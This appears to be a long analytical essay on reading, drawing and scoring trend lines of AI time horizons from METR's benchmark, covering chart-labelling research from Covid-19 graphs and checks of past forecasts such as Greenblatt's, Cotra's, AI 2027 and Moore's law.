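If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a task would take an OpenAI researcher, familiarity with the workplace could explain much of the 33-fold gap. METR found that familiarity made a difference of 5 to 18 times for its own software, and dividing 33 by that leaves a gap of about 2 to 7 times. Ordinary variation in human speed matters less, because ErnestScribbler found that it accounts for a factor of only 2.3.

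People also behave differently from a test suite, which can bias the success rate. A researcher may correct an agent that would have recovered by itself, and the task then no longer counts as an unassisted success. Researchers who see agents improve may give them harder work, which holds the success rate down. Avoiding tasks that look hopeless could bias it upward.

Naam's post responds to three objections from critics. One is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. This does little to weaken the ratio of 33, because METR's direct measurements give nearly the same time horizon. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. That could affect the comparison with the frontier, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's work with its own models.

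The third objection, about impossible tasks, is stronger. Suppose nobody could complete 15% of the tasks that researchers hand over, because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. An agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. With METR's average slope, that cuts the 80% time horizon to a fifth, but the 50% time horizon only to about two thirds. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete every possible task to have an 80% time horizon above zero. Comparisons at 50% success are less sensitive to impossible tasks, and the gap is smaller there. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's data.

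If familiarity and impossible tasks each inflated the ratio fivefold, correcting for both would reduce it from 33 to 1.3. Nobody has measured either effect at OpenAI, so the gap may still be real, but we can't use the ratio to estimate how much worse models are at real research than at METR's tasks.

METR replies that it never equated the two. On its chart page, it says it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and in its note it warns that people can't simply delegate every task shorter than a model's time horizon. In the same note, METR still stands by the long-run slope for software and research tasks. This defends the line as a measurement, but it is less help to forecasters who use the line to predict when AI will automate research at real companies, because they need to know how success on the suite translates into success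 at work. Naam's comparison gives them a good reason to demand internal data.

Unassisted success rates also understate how much agents are worth to the people who use them. In answer to a hypothetical question in a survey reported by OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep its coding agents. OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 12-minute time horizon because the intern works under human direction, while the time horizon measures work done without it.

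### "5,000 times more capable"

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that an economy organised around growth makes advanced AI more dangerous. To support this, they fit an exponential to METR's 80% time horizons from 2019 to 2025, with a doubling time of about seven months. They conclude that by 2030 AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5, but add that it is not yet clear whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

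The arithmetic is correct, since a factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings, which take about seven years at that rate. The mistake is to treat the 5,000-fold growth as more than growth in the length of the tasks.

The ratio between two models' time horizons has little to do with the ratio between their success rates, which varies with task length. GPT-4 had a 50% time horizon of 5.4 minutes on the original tasks, so a model with a horizon 5,000 times as long would reach 450 hours. If success rates fall with task length at METR's average slope, GPT-4 would succeed on a one-minute task about 81% of the time and the later model almost always, which makes it 1.2 times as successful. On a 167-hour task, their chances would be about 0.15% and 70%, a ratio of roughly 470. There is no reason to treat either ratio as the ratio of capability.

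Changing the tasks also changes the ratio. GPT-5's time horizon was about 25 times GPT-4's on METR's original suite and about 60 times GPT-4's on the enlarged suite of January 2026. The models had not changed, so the larger ratio doesn't mean that GPT-5 became more capable relative to GPT-4.

In *General capability*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that questioned the evidence for acceleration, Lewis (2026) argues that AI capability has no unit that always represents the same improvement, the way one degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. Lewis thinks benchmark scores can usually rank models but can't establish how much better one is than another. Calling a model "times more capable" would also require a scale with a true zero, which capability scores such as the ECI lack. Human time has a true zero, so ratios of task length are meaningful, but they compare only task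 lengths.

O'Neill and colleagues could have written that, if the old trend continues, models in 2030 will complete with 80% success software tasks about 5,000 times as long as those GPT-4 could. On METR's original suite, that would mean going from tasks that take a skilled person about one minute to tasks that take about 90 hours.

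## Drawing and labelling the lines so that readers are not misled

Many misreadings of a trend line come from how it was drawn. Without labels, a guide line drawn at a chosen rate looks the same as a line fitted to the data. People also make errors when they extend a curve by eye, which psychologists have measured since the 1970s.

### The guides on the Covid-19 charts

In March 2020, the Financial Times and the New York Times published log-scale charts of Covid-19 cases and deaths by country. Each country's line began on the day it passed a set count, such as its 100th case, so early and late outbreaks started at the same point on the chart. Straight guide lines behind the countries' lines had labels such as "doubles every two days" and "doubles every three days". In *A Sobering But Remarkable Chart*, Baudin (2020) praised the New York Times version for putting each country's name directly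 on its line.

Guide lines let a reader estimate a growth rate by comparing slopes. If a country's line runs parallel to the three-day guide, its cases are doubling every three days. This is hard to see on a linear scale. The New York Times' *A Different Way* noted that the spread in the United States looked similar to Italy's on a linear scale, while the log scale showed American infections still doubling about every three days.

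A line's position relative to the guides shows its average growth rate since the start, which can differ from its current rate. Suppose a country starts at 100 cases, doubles every two days for ten days, and then slows to doubling once a week. On day 17 it has 6,400 cases, which is still above the guide for doubling every three days (about 5,100), even though its growth slowed a week earlier.

### Placing guides on a time-horizon chart

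A guide needs a starting date, a starting height and a doubling time. All the guides on a chart should share one starting point, so that they fan out from it. Guides with different starting points can cross, and a model could then lie above the four-month guide but below the seven-month one.

The table shows how much the starting point matters, using METR's figures for two Claude models.

| Start of the fan | Model | Measured | 7-month guide | 4-month guide |
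|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 4.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| o3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 hours | 10.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 6.8 hours | 8.1 hours |

Opus 4.6 is 11% above the four-month guide if the fan starts at o3, and almost 50% above it if the fan starts at Opus 4.5. An error in the starting model's time horizon also shifts every guide in the fan. It is usually safer to start the fan on the fitted line, at the beginning of the period under discussion, and to mark that point on the chart.

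Two or three guide lines are enough if their rates are far apart. Lines for doubling times of 3.6 and 4 months would differ by only 26% after a year, or about 4 millimetres on a logarithmic chart 20 centimetres tall that runs from 2 seconds to 27 hours. Lines for doubling times of 4 and 7 months are easy to tell apart.

Each guide should be labelled with its doubling time. In an experiment in *Intuition and exponential growth*, people estimated how many cases of a disease a country would have after 30 days. The correct answer was about 13,000. People who were told that cases grew by 9% a day gave a median answer of 5,000, and 65% guessed too low. People who were given the same growth as a doubling time gave a median answer of 15,000, and 41% guessed too low. On an AI chart, "doubles every four months" is therefore a better label than "grows 700% a year".

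Every line should change from solid to dashed after the last observation, so that dashes mean only that nobody has measured anything there yet. Guides can be thin and grey, and the fitted line thicker and darker, so that readers can tell them apart.

### When readers take a guide for a forecast

On 21 September 2020, the British government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, presented a chart on which daily Covid-19 cases doubled every seven days and reached about 50,000 by mid-October. In the *Chief Scientific Advisor and Chief Medical Officer briefing on coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020), he called it "not a prediction" and said the assumption of steady doubling was "quite a big if". Critics still judged it as a prediction and called it implausible.

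The chart showed only one rate. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found that this rate was at the faster end of the available estimates. The government's advisory group had estimated growth of 2 to 7% a day, which means doubling every 10 to 35 days. A 10-day doubling time would have meant about 21,600 cases on 13 October instead of 49,000, and a 20-day doubling time about 8,000. Full Fact redrew the chart with a range of doubling times, which made it much clearer that the original line was one possibility among several.

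*Tracking UK Covid-19 cases* (Oke, Howdon and Heneghan, 2020) followed the data day by day and showed that reported cases did not reach 49,000 on 13 October. But the Jersey Evening Post reported that by the end of that month, government scientists were confident that there were more than 50,000 *infections* a day. Deaths had also passed 200 a day a few weeks earlier than Vallance had warned. Because testing finds only some infections, supporters and critics could each cite a number. A guide's label should therefore name the quantity as well as the rate.

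Heneghan argued in *How is the Vallance Covid projection working out?* that people will check any statement about the future against what happens, whether the speaker calls it a prediction, a projection or an illustration. The words "if this rate continues" belong on the chart itself, because people often share an image without its maker's explanation.

### How people extend a curve by eye

In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summarise the answers with a simple model. If the true series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if the factor were

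α × e^(βb)

Here α reflects a person's general willingness to name large numbers, and β is the share of the exponent that the person takes into account. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the series above, b is 1 and the correct value five steps later is 22,026. With α at 1, the model predicts that people would answer 403 if they saw the numbers and 181 if they saw the graph.

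In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 students three, five or seven numbers covering the same range and asked them to extend the series. For a series ending at 148, the fitted results correspond to an answer of about 780 from three numbers and 320 from seven, when the correct value was about 8,100. They attribute this to people looking at the differences between neighbouring values, which are smaller when the values are closer together. Adding more models to a linear AI chart may therefore not correct a reader's underestimate.

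People underestimate exponential growth less on a log scale because it turns the curve into a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. When growth averaged 31% a day, estimates from log graphs were close to correct, while those from linear graphs were too low. At the fastest growth rates, people underestimated on both scales, and did worst with a linear axis that extended far above the data. The height of the axis made no difference on log graphs. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, by Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), 521 people extended straight trends accurately but underestimated noisy exponential ones, and a log scale reduced this bias.

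Even when a trend is straight, a correctly fitted line can look slightly too flat. Dehaene (2025), in *La perception des graphiques*, a lecture series at the Collège de France, reports that people fitting a line by eye choose the one with the smallest perpendicular distances to the points. Least squares uses vertical distances, which gives a flatter line. If the seven record-setting models of 2025, with their R² of 0.88 and doubling time of 147 days, were spread equally far across and up the page, a line drawn by eye would be about 7% steeper, for a doubling time of 138 days.

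Dehaene also describes experiments with graphs of 18 dots, in which up to four dots came from a different trend. People who had no warning gave these outliers full weight. When told to ignore outliers, people gave them less weight, especially if the main trend was steep. A short note beside a doubtful point is therefore worth including.

Empty space around the points also affects how strong a trend looks. In a 1982 experiment that Dehaene cites, people judged the same correlation to be stronger when wider axes squeezed the dots into a smaller area. Extending an AI chart to 2030 to make room for a projection squeezes the measured points in the same way. A separate panel with only the measured points would show their real scatter.

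### What each scale hides

The case against log scales comes mainly from survey experiments in 2020. Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 US residents the country's Covid-19 deaths on either a linear or a log graph and asked in which of two weeks deaths had risen more (*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, 2020). In the linear group, 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% in the log group, though both groups were about equally confident (*The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, 2020).

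The answer to that question is a difference in the number of deaths, which only the linear graph shows directly. But the log group also did worse at predicting deaths a week later. Its average guess was 71,250, while the linear group's was 63,429 and the actual figure was 54,256. Growth was slowing at the time, so anyone who continued the earlier straight stretch of the log graph would have guessed too high. The axis may have made this worse, since it had no label between 10,000 and 100,000, according to a reader's comment under the article.

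*Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment* (Ryan and Evers, 2020) also found that people who saw log graphs made less accurate predictions and were less concerned about the disease. Education reduced these effects but did not remove them. By contrast, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* (Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues, 2020) found that the scale made no difference to 2,500 Canadians' support for confinement or to when they expected to return to work. The study did not test whether people understood the graphs, so its result does not conflict with the finding that many people misread them.

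*Is my visualization better than yours?* compared linear and log scales and found neither better overall. People described data more easily on the linear scale but tended to underestimate growth, while on the log scale they predicted more easily but tended to overestimate it.

On a chart of time horizons, a linear axis flattens the early years so much that a change in their growth rate is invisible. A log axis hides absolute amounts. The rise from 12 to 27 hours adds 15 hours but takes up less height than a rise from 2 to 5 seconds. A log axis also makes a slowdown look small. After a year, a time horizon that doubles every four months is 2.4 times as long as one that doubles every seven months, but the two lines are less than two centimetres apart on the 20-centimetre chart.

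For projections, the log chart should come first, because the question is whether the growth rate has changed. Axis labels at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and a note that each step up doubles the task length, would make the doublings clear. A small linear panel next to the log chart would show the absolute amounts.

### Common faults and how to repair them

Readers are most likely to mistake a guide line drawn at a chosen rate for a fitted one when it is drawn through the newest data point, because it is made to match the data there. Starting the line earlier avoids this, and the label can add "chosen rate, not fitted".

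A shaded band may cover only the uncertainty in past measurements, even though it looks like the full range of likely outcomes. METR's 80% range for one-month tasks covered only that uncertainty, and the warning appeared only in the caption. The band itself should have a label such as "range if the 2019–2025 trend continues", and a separate line can show what happens if the trend changes.

Without error bars, readers are more likely to treat every new record as progress. METR says in its note on limitations that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Error bars show how uncertain each estimate is, but they can mislead on a linear axis. For METR's original estimate of Claude Opus 4.5, the upper half of the bar would be about five times as long as the lower half on a linear axis, but only one and a half times as long on a log axis. Overlapping bars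 also don't prove that two models are equally good, because the models' estimates share some errors and comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than the bars suggest.

Combining results from old and new task suites on one trend line can create a jump that doesn't reflect any change in the models. On METR's original suite, o3 has a time horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5 has one of 137 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 208 days. If a chart kept the old figure for o3 but used the January 2026 figure for GPT-5 from the new suite, about 212 minutes, the doubling time would fall to 96 days. METR shows the two suites separately on its chart page and lists its corrections by date. A chart that has to combine them should use a different symbol for each suite, mark where the suite changes, and plot at least a few models on both.

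Chart makers can reasonably leave weaker models out of a frontier line, but they should disclose this on the chart because the selection affects the slope. They can show the models left out of the fit as pale dots. They should also list important models that nobody has measured in the caption, because readers can't otherwise tell them from models that were measured but didn't set a record.

The label on a horizontal target line should give the line's value, the reason for choosing it, the success rate, and whether a month means working or calendar hours. The reason should be included even if it is only that the value is a round number.

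### A model caption

This caption would suit a log-scale chart of METR's January 2026 results, with a fitted line, two guides and a projection:

> **Time horizons of frontier AI models released from 2023 to 2025.** A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. Each labelled step up doubles the task length. Vertical bars show 95% confidence intervals. All points come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, which are mostly in software. Pale dots are models left out of the fit. The dark line is fitted to 11 frontier models and doubles every 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161). The grey guides start on the fitted line in March 2023 and double every four and seven months, rates that were chosen rather than fitted. Lines are dashed where there are no measurements. The shaded band shows where the fitted line could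 run if the trend continues, and does not account for the chance that the trend changes. The target of 167 hours is one month of full-time work, roughly the time a new employee needs to become useful.

### A checklist for charts in the news

- Look for the last measured point. How much of the line lies beyond it?
- Did someone fit the line to the points or choose its rate?
- Does each step up the axis add a fixed amount or multiply by one?
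- How wide are the error bars on the newest models?
- Do all the points come from the same version of the test?
- Which models are missing, and why does the line start where it does?
- What does the shaded band assume will stay the same?
- Why does the target matter, and what success rate does it require?

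## Comparing past projections with what happened

Several well-known projections of AI progress are now old enough to check. METR has changed its tasks twice since the first time-horizon lines appeared, so a fair check has to separate changes in the models from changes in the test.

### How to score a projection

An analyst should score a projection as first published, with its original slope, starting level, success rate and task suite, because later accounts can misreport these. In November 2026, Newsroom America reported that METR's original plot had shown task length doubling every four months. METR gives about seven months for the original data. Starting from one hour in early 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives 8 hours by November 2026, while a four-month doubling time gives 38.

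If the task suite has changed, the analyst can shift the line by the ratio of the starting model's new time horizon to its old one. This corrects the line's level but not its slope, which also changes if the new tasks raise some models' results and lower others'.

The size of the miss is then

miss in doublings = log₂(measured / projected)

Multiplying a projection's error in doublings by the line's doubling time converts the error into months. Suppose a line that doubles every seven months projects 8 hours for a date on which models reach 16 hours. The projection is one doubling too low, so the line reaches 16 hours seven months after the models did.

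Measuring a projection's miss in doublings is better for comparing lines with different slopes, because the same number of doublings takes fewer months on a steeper line. Half a doubling is two months when the doubling time is four months, and three and a half when it is seven. Months are more useful to someone who planned around a date. Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI models between 2 and 30 minutes, so a miss of one doubling means less in that range than above it.

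Doubling times don't apply to a score without a true zero, but dividing a forecast's error by the score's yearly increase still expresses the error as time. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 169 for the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of the year. The top score was then rising by 15.5 points a year. A result of 177 would be 8 points above the forecast, or about six months of progress at that rate.

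### Holding out later models

An analyst without an old projection to check can fit a line only to models released before a chosen date, then compare it with models released later. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) did this in *The Customer Is the Builder*, a study of whether companies will build their own software instead of buying it. They chose February 2025 as the cut-off because coding agents arrived then.

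All eight later frontier models had longer time horizons than the early trend predicted. The median ratio of measured to predicted time horizon was 3.6. That is 1.8 doublings, or about a year of progress if the time horizon doubles every seven months.

This comparison tests the earlier trend, but not a forecast anyone could have made in February 2025, because Malo and colleagues used time horizons from METR's January 2026 suite, which METR assembled after seeing how the newer models behaved. The result also depends on the cut-off date. A cut-off just before a period of fast progress makes the earlier trend look worse than a cut-off in the middle of one. The usual remedy is to repeat the comparison with many cut-offs, as Epoch AI did when it compared curve shapes.

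The same paper projects from a line fitted to models released since 2023, which doubles every 129 days and reaches 40 hours around December 2026. That puts the line at 32 to 38 hours on 20 November, depending on when in December it reaches 40. Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours on that day, a quarter to a half of a doubling lower. This is a small miss for this chart, but the 27 hours came from a new suite. The projection can't be checked on the old suite because, according to Malo and colleagues, METR has stopped updating that series, which ends with models released in April 2026.

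### The lines of early 2025

In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour. The two obvious ways to extend the trend from there were to use METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months or the shorter doubling time of the recent trend. The *AI 2027* forecasters, quoted by titotal, put the recent doubling time at 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, but noted that this estimate came from few data points. The familiar four-month doubling time lies between the two.

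The next table extends all three lines from one hour and compares them with METR's measurements nine and 21 months later.

| Doubling time | November 2025 | Miss | November 2026 | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.4 hours | 1.1 doublings too low | 8 hours | 1.8 doublings too low |
| 4 months | 4.8 hours | 0.2 too low | 38 hours | 0.5 too high |
| 3.5 months | 5.9 hours | 0.2 too high | 64 hours | 1.2 too high |
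| Measured | 5.3 hours | | up to 27 hours | |

By November 2026, the models were about a year ahead of the seven-month line, two months behind the four-month line, and more than four months behind the 3.5-month line.

The November 2025 comparison is cleaner because the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 both come from the January 2026 suite. The seven-month line falls just below Opus 4.5's 95% interval, which starts at 2.8 hours. That alone doesn't rule out the line, since the one-hour estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also uncertain.

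The comparison for November 2026 covers more time but mixes two task suites. The seven-month line could be right only if the new tasks produced time horizons 3.4 times as long as the old ones did. When METR changed its tasks in January, its estimates for GPT-5 and two versions of GPT-4 changed by factors of 1.5 to 2.3. A factor of 3.4 is possible but would be unusually large, and it would have to come on top of the shortfall that had already appeared by November 2025. It is fairly safe to conclude that a seven-month doubling time was too slow for this period.

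Going from one hour to 27 in 21 months is a doubling every 4.4 months. If the 27 hours is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the doubling time could be anywhere from 3.6 to 5.6 months, so we can't tell from the data which faster rate was right.

They also can't show whether growth sped up or slowed during 2026, because the 27-hour figure and the earlier ones come from different tasks.

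METR projected that models would be able to do month-long tasks in mid-2028 or later, and it is too early to check this. If the length of tasks models can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach one month in 2027, sooner than METR projected.

### Greenblatt's forecasts of August 2025

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought very fast progress was plausible because companies were greatly increasing reinforcement learning and training larger models. With progress that fast, the 50% time horizon might have reached eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. METR's estimates first passed eight hours six months later, with Claude Opus 4.6.

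Greenblatt responded by lowering the chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He thought it unlikely that models would manage one-month tasks with 80% success by the start of 2028, and expected large gaps between that level and full automation. He also cautioned that the faster growth of 2025 might have been a single jump with o3, followed by growth closer to the old pace. On METR's January suite, the time horizon doubled about every 158 days between o3 and Opus 4.5, compared with the 210 days Greenblatt gave as the historical figure. This is only weak evidence against a single jump, because the low end of Opus 4.5's interval would give a doubling time of well over a year.

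Greenblatt wrote in the same post that he expected doubling times of around 170 days for the next two years, and two-week time horizons around the start of 2028. That forecast can now be scored, but the score depends on which figure for GPT-5 the trend line starts from.

| GPT-5's time horizon | Projection for 20 November 2026 | Miss against 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite: 2.3 hours | 15.5 hours | 0.8 doublings too low |
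| January 2026 suite: 3.5 hours | 24 hours | 0.2 doublings too low |

Greenblatt had only the first figure, but the second is a better match for later results because METR built both later suites to include longer tasks. The forecast looks very good with the second figure. It is four and a half months late with the first, but still much closer than the seven-month line.

Greenblatt also gave about a 25% chance that models would complete one-month tasks with 80% success by the start of 2028. At the time, this required the 80% time horizon to double every 96 days. The ratios in METR's earlier data suggest that the best public models now have 80% time horizons of 5 to 7 hours. If so, the horizon must now double every 80 to 89 days, which means that progress over the past fifteen months, though fast, was slower than the forecast required.

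### Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026

In January, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by 31 December. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th-to-80th-percentile range of 15 to about 40 hours. According to the post on Planned Obsolescence, METR would have to make new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately.

By 5 March, after METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Cotra looked at the tasks behind the estimate and didn't take the exact number literally. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now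 guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

With less than a month left in the year, the January forecast looks more accurate than the one that replaced it. METR's figure of 27 hours is 0.2 doublings above the January median, well inside the range, and 1.9 doublings below the replacement's 100 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach only about 35 hours by the end of the year.

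The two forecasts cover slightly different quantities, however. The January forecast was for the figure METR would report, while the March forecast was for the true time horizon on tasks like those in the old suite, which Cotra doubted METR would be able to measure. If the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks of the same length, the true figure on the old kind of task could be well above 27 hours. The episode does show how far a forecast can move because of one model, whose interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

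Cotra's scoring of an earlier set of forecasts, for 2025, includes a miss that may have come mostly from the starting figure. Cotra predicted that leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue would rise from $4.5 billion to about $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion, a miss of 0.8 doublings. A friend put the 2024 starting figure at about $6.4 billion. The same growth from that level would have given $24 billion, a miss of only 0.3 doublings.

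### AI 2027

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project scored its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The paper expresses each result as a pace. If progress that takes six months in the scenario takes ten months in reality, the pace is 0.6.

In 2025, the measured quantities changed on average at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The 65% average gives each category of prediction equal weight. Weighting each prediction equally raises it to 75%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew roughly as expected. The forecasters preferred to weight categories equally, which is reasonable because seven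 predictions about one input shouldn't count as seven successes.

They calculated that METR's 80% time horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph they had published, which contained an error. The 1.04 figure is a fair score for the model, but the projection that readers saw in 2025 should be judged by the 0.66 figure.

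Some readers noticed the gap early. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (tdo, 2025), reported GPT-5's 80% time horizon as 25 minutes. A commenter pointed out that the published curve projected four hours by the end of the year. Reaching that would have taken more than three doublings in under five months.

The forecasts for the end of 2026 are much further apart. The first two rows below use *AI 2027*'s central starting values, 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, counted from April 2025. The third row shows the trajectory used for the score of 1.04. That trajectory comes from simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario.

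| Curve | 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 6 hours |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 16 hours |
| Trajectory that matches the scenario | about three working weeks (120 hours) |

METR's series contains one direct comparison. Malo and colleagues report that the model with the longest 50% time horizon in the series, released in April 2026, had an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours. The 50% horizon of 27 hours reported in November suggests an 80% horizon of 5 to 7 hours, which would grow to 6 to 9 hours by the end of December at the current rate. The projection that assumes a constant doubling time is closest. The accelerating projection, which was on track in February, is now about four doublings too high, because an accelerating curve stays near an exponential at first and then quickly rises above it.

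On another measure, the scenario has been too slow. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already speeding up AI progress by an amount that the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. Both results can be right, since the length of task AI can complete with 80% success and how much AI speeds up a company's research are different quantities, but this means a single number can't summarize how accurate *AI 2027* is.

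The score for 2025 also poorly predicted what the AI Futures Project's forecasters would soon believe. In February the project stretched the scenario to fit the slower pace and allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff. In the adjusted scenario, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence fell between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later, the forecasters expected AI that could replace a company's AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

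### Moore's 1965 line and its revision

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. A log-scale chart in the paper showed the number of components on the most economical chip, with five points, one for 1959 and one for each year from 1962 to 1965. The number had been doubling about every year. Moore extended the line ten years, from about 64 components in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975.

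Moore had only five data points, but his projection of ten doublings in those ten years was close. He later recalled that the industry had managed about nine.

In 1975 Moore revised the slope, expecting the number of components to double only every two years from around the end of the decade. Chips had gained components because they got larger, their parts got smaller, and engineers found layouts that wasted less space. He made the change because he thought the gains from better layouts were nearly exhausted.

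The slower rate lasted much longer than the first one. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021. That is 24.6 doublings in 50 years, or about one every two years. Extending the 1965 line for a second decade would have given a thousandfold increase from 1975 to 1985, whereas doubling every two years gives a 32-fold increase. People remember the corrected line as Moore's law, though growth along it was faster in some periods than in others. titotal cites this variation to argue that a forecaster should estimate the long-run slope rather than the latest one.

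For METR's chart, the advice would have failed so far. From early 2025, the long-run slope missed by more than the recent one.

### OpenAI's compute trend

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, plotted the computing power used in the largest AI training runs. It had grown about 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. They warned against assuming that the trend would soon end, but acknowledged that cost would eventually limit it.

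A doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of about 11.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 million to about $200 billion in five years, less any savings from cheaper chips.

Growth slowed almost immediately after the last point on the original chart, AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learnt the board game Go by playing against itself. The trend implied training runs more than 500 times as large as AlphaGo Zero's by the time OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, but GPT-3 used only about twice as much computing power. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered many more systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and about every ten months for the largest models since late 2015.

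Computing power for AI kept growing exponentially for years, so the 2018 chart was right about the general shape. But its slope came from a period that started with an experiment using little computing power and ended with one using an unusually large amount. Growth in the computing power used for single training runs may since have paused for a time. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, though it stressed that it was extremely uncertain.

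AI models kept improving through the slowdown, partly because of better algorithms. A forecaster who treated training compute as a measure of capability in 2018 would have been wrong about compute by many doublings and would have learned little about how capable models would be.

### Famous lines are a selected sample

We can't use these cases to estimate how often trend lines succeed, because each is famous for something unusual. Moore's line worked for a very long time, *AI 2027* gave very early dates, and OpenAI's trend had a very steep slope. Nobody collects the many lines that drew little notice, either when they appeared or when they turned out to be wrong.

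Picking out the most accurate projection after the fact can make a lucky guess look like skill. Suppose ten analysts had each extended a line from one hour in February 2025, using doubling times from 3 to 7.5 months in half-month steps. The line with a 4.5-month doubling time would have given 25 hours for November 2026, almost exactly METR's figure. One of the ten lines was bound to come close, even if every analyst had guessed.

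A record of predictions is more informative when it includes the misses. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them in the next edition. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. The 48% hit rate is hard to compare with anyone else's because it depends on how bold the predictions were and because the report's own staff graded them.

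Surveys also help, because they record many people's forecasts before the outcomes are known. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, covers a survey from the start of 2025. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81%. However, they underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two.

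### Successive points are not independent tests

If each new model were independently as likely to land above the line as below it, the chance of eight in a row landing above it would be 1 in 256. The hold-out test by Malo and colleagues is much weaker evidence than that, because its eight models share the measurement errors that Kwa and colleagues described and build on their predecessors. A single real jump in capability would put every later model above the old line, even if growth then returned to its old rate.

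It is better to score only the change in a projection's error since the last check, so that earlier error isn't counted twice. The seven-month line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 1.1 doublings too low by November 2025 and 1.8 too low by November 2026. The second year therefore added only about 0.6 doublings, and part of that may come from the change of suite.

Other benchmarks offer less of an independent check than their number suggests. Epoch AI cautions that the three measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which AI companies have deliberately targeted. Checking a trend line against both METR's tasks and several coding benchmarks therefore largely repeats the same test. Work that is hard to check automatically would provide a more independent test, but there are not yet enough measurements of it to draw a line.
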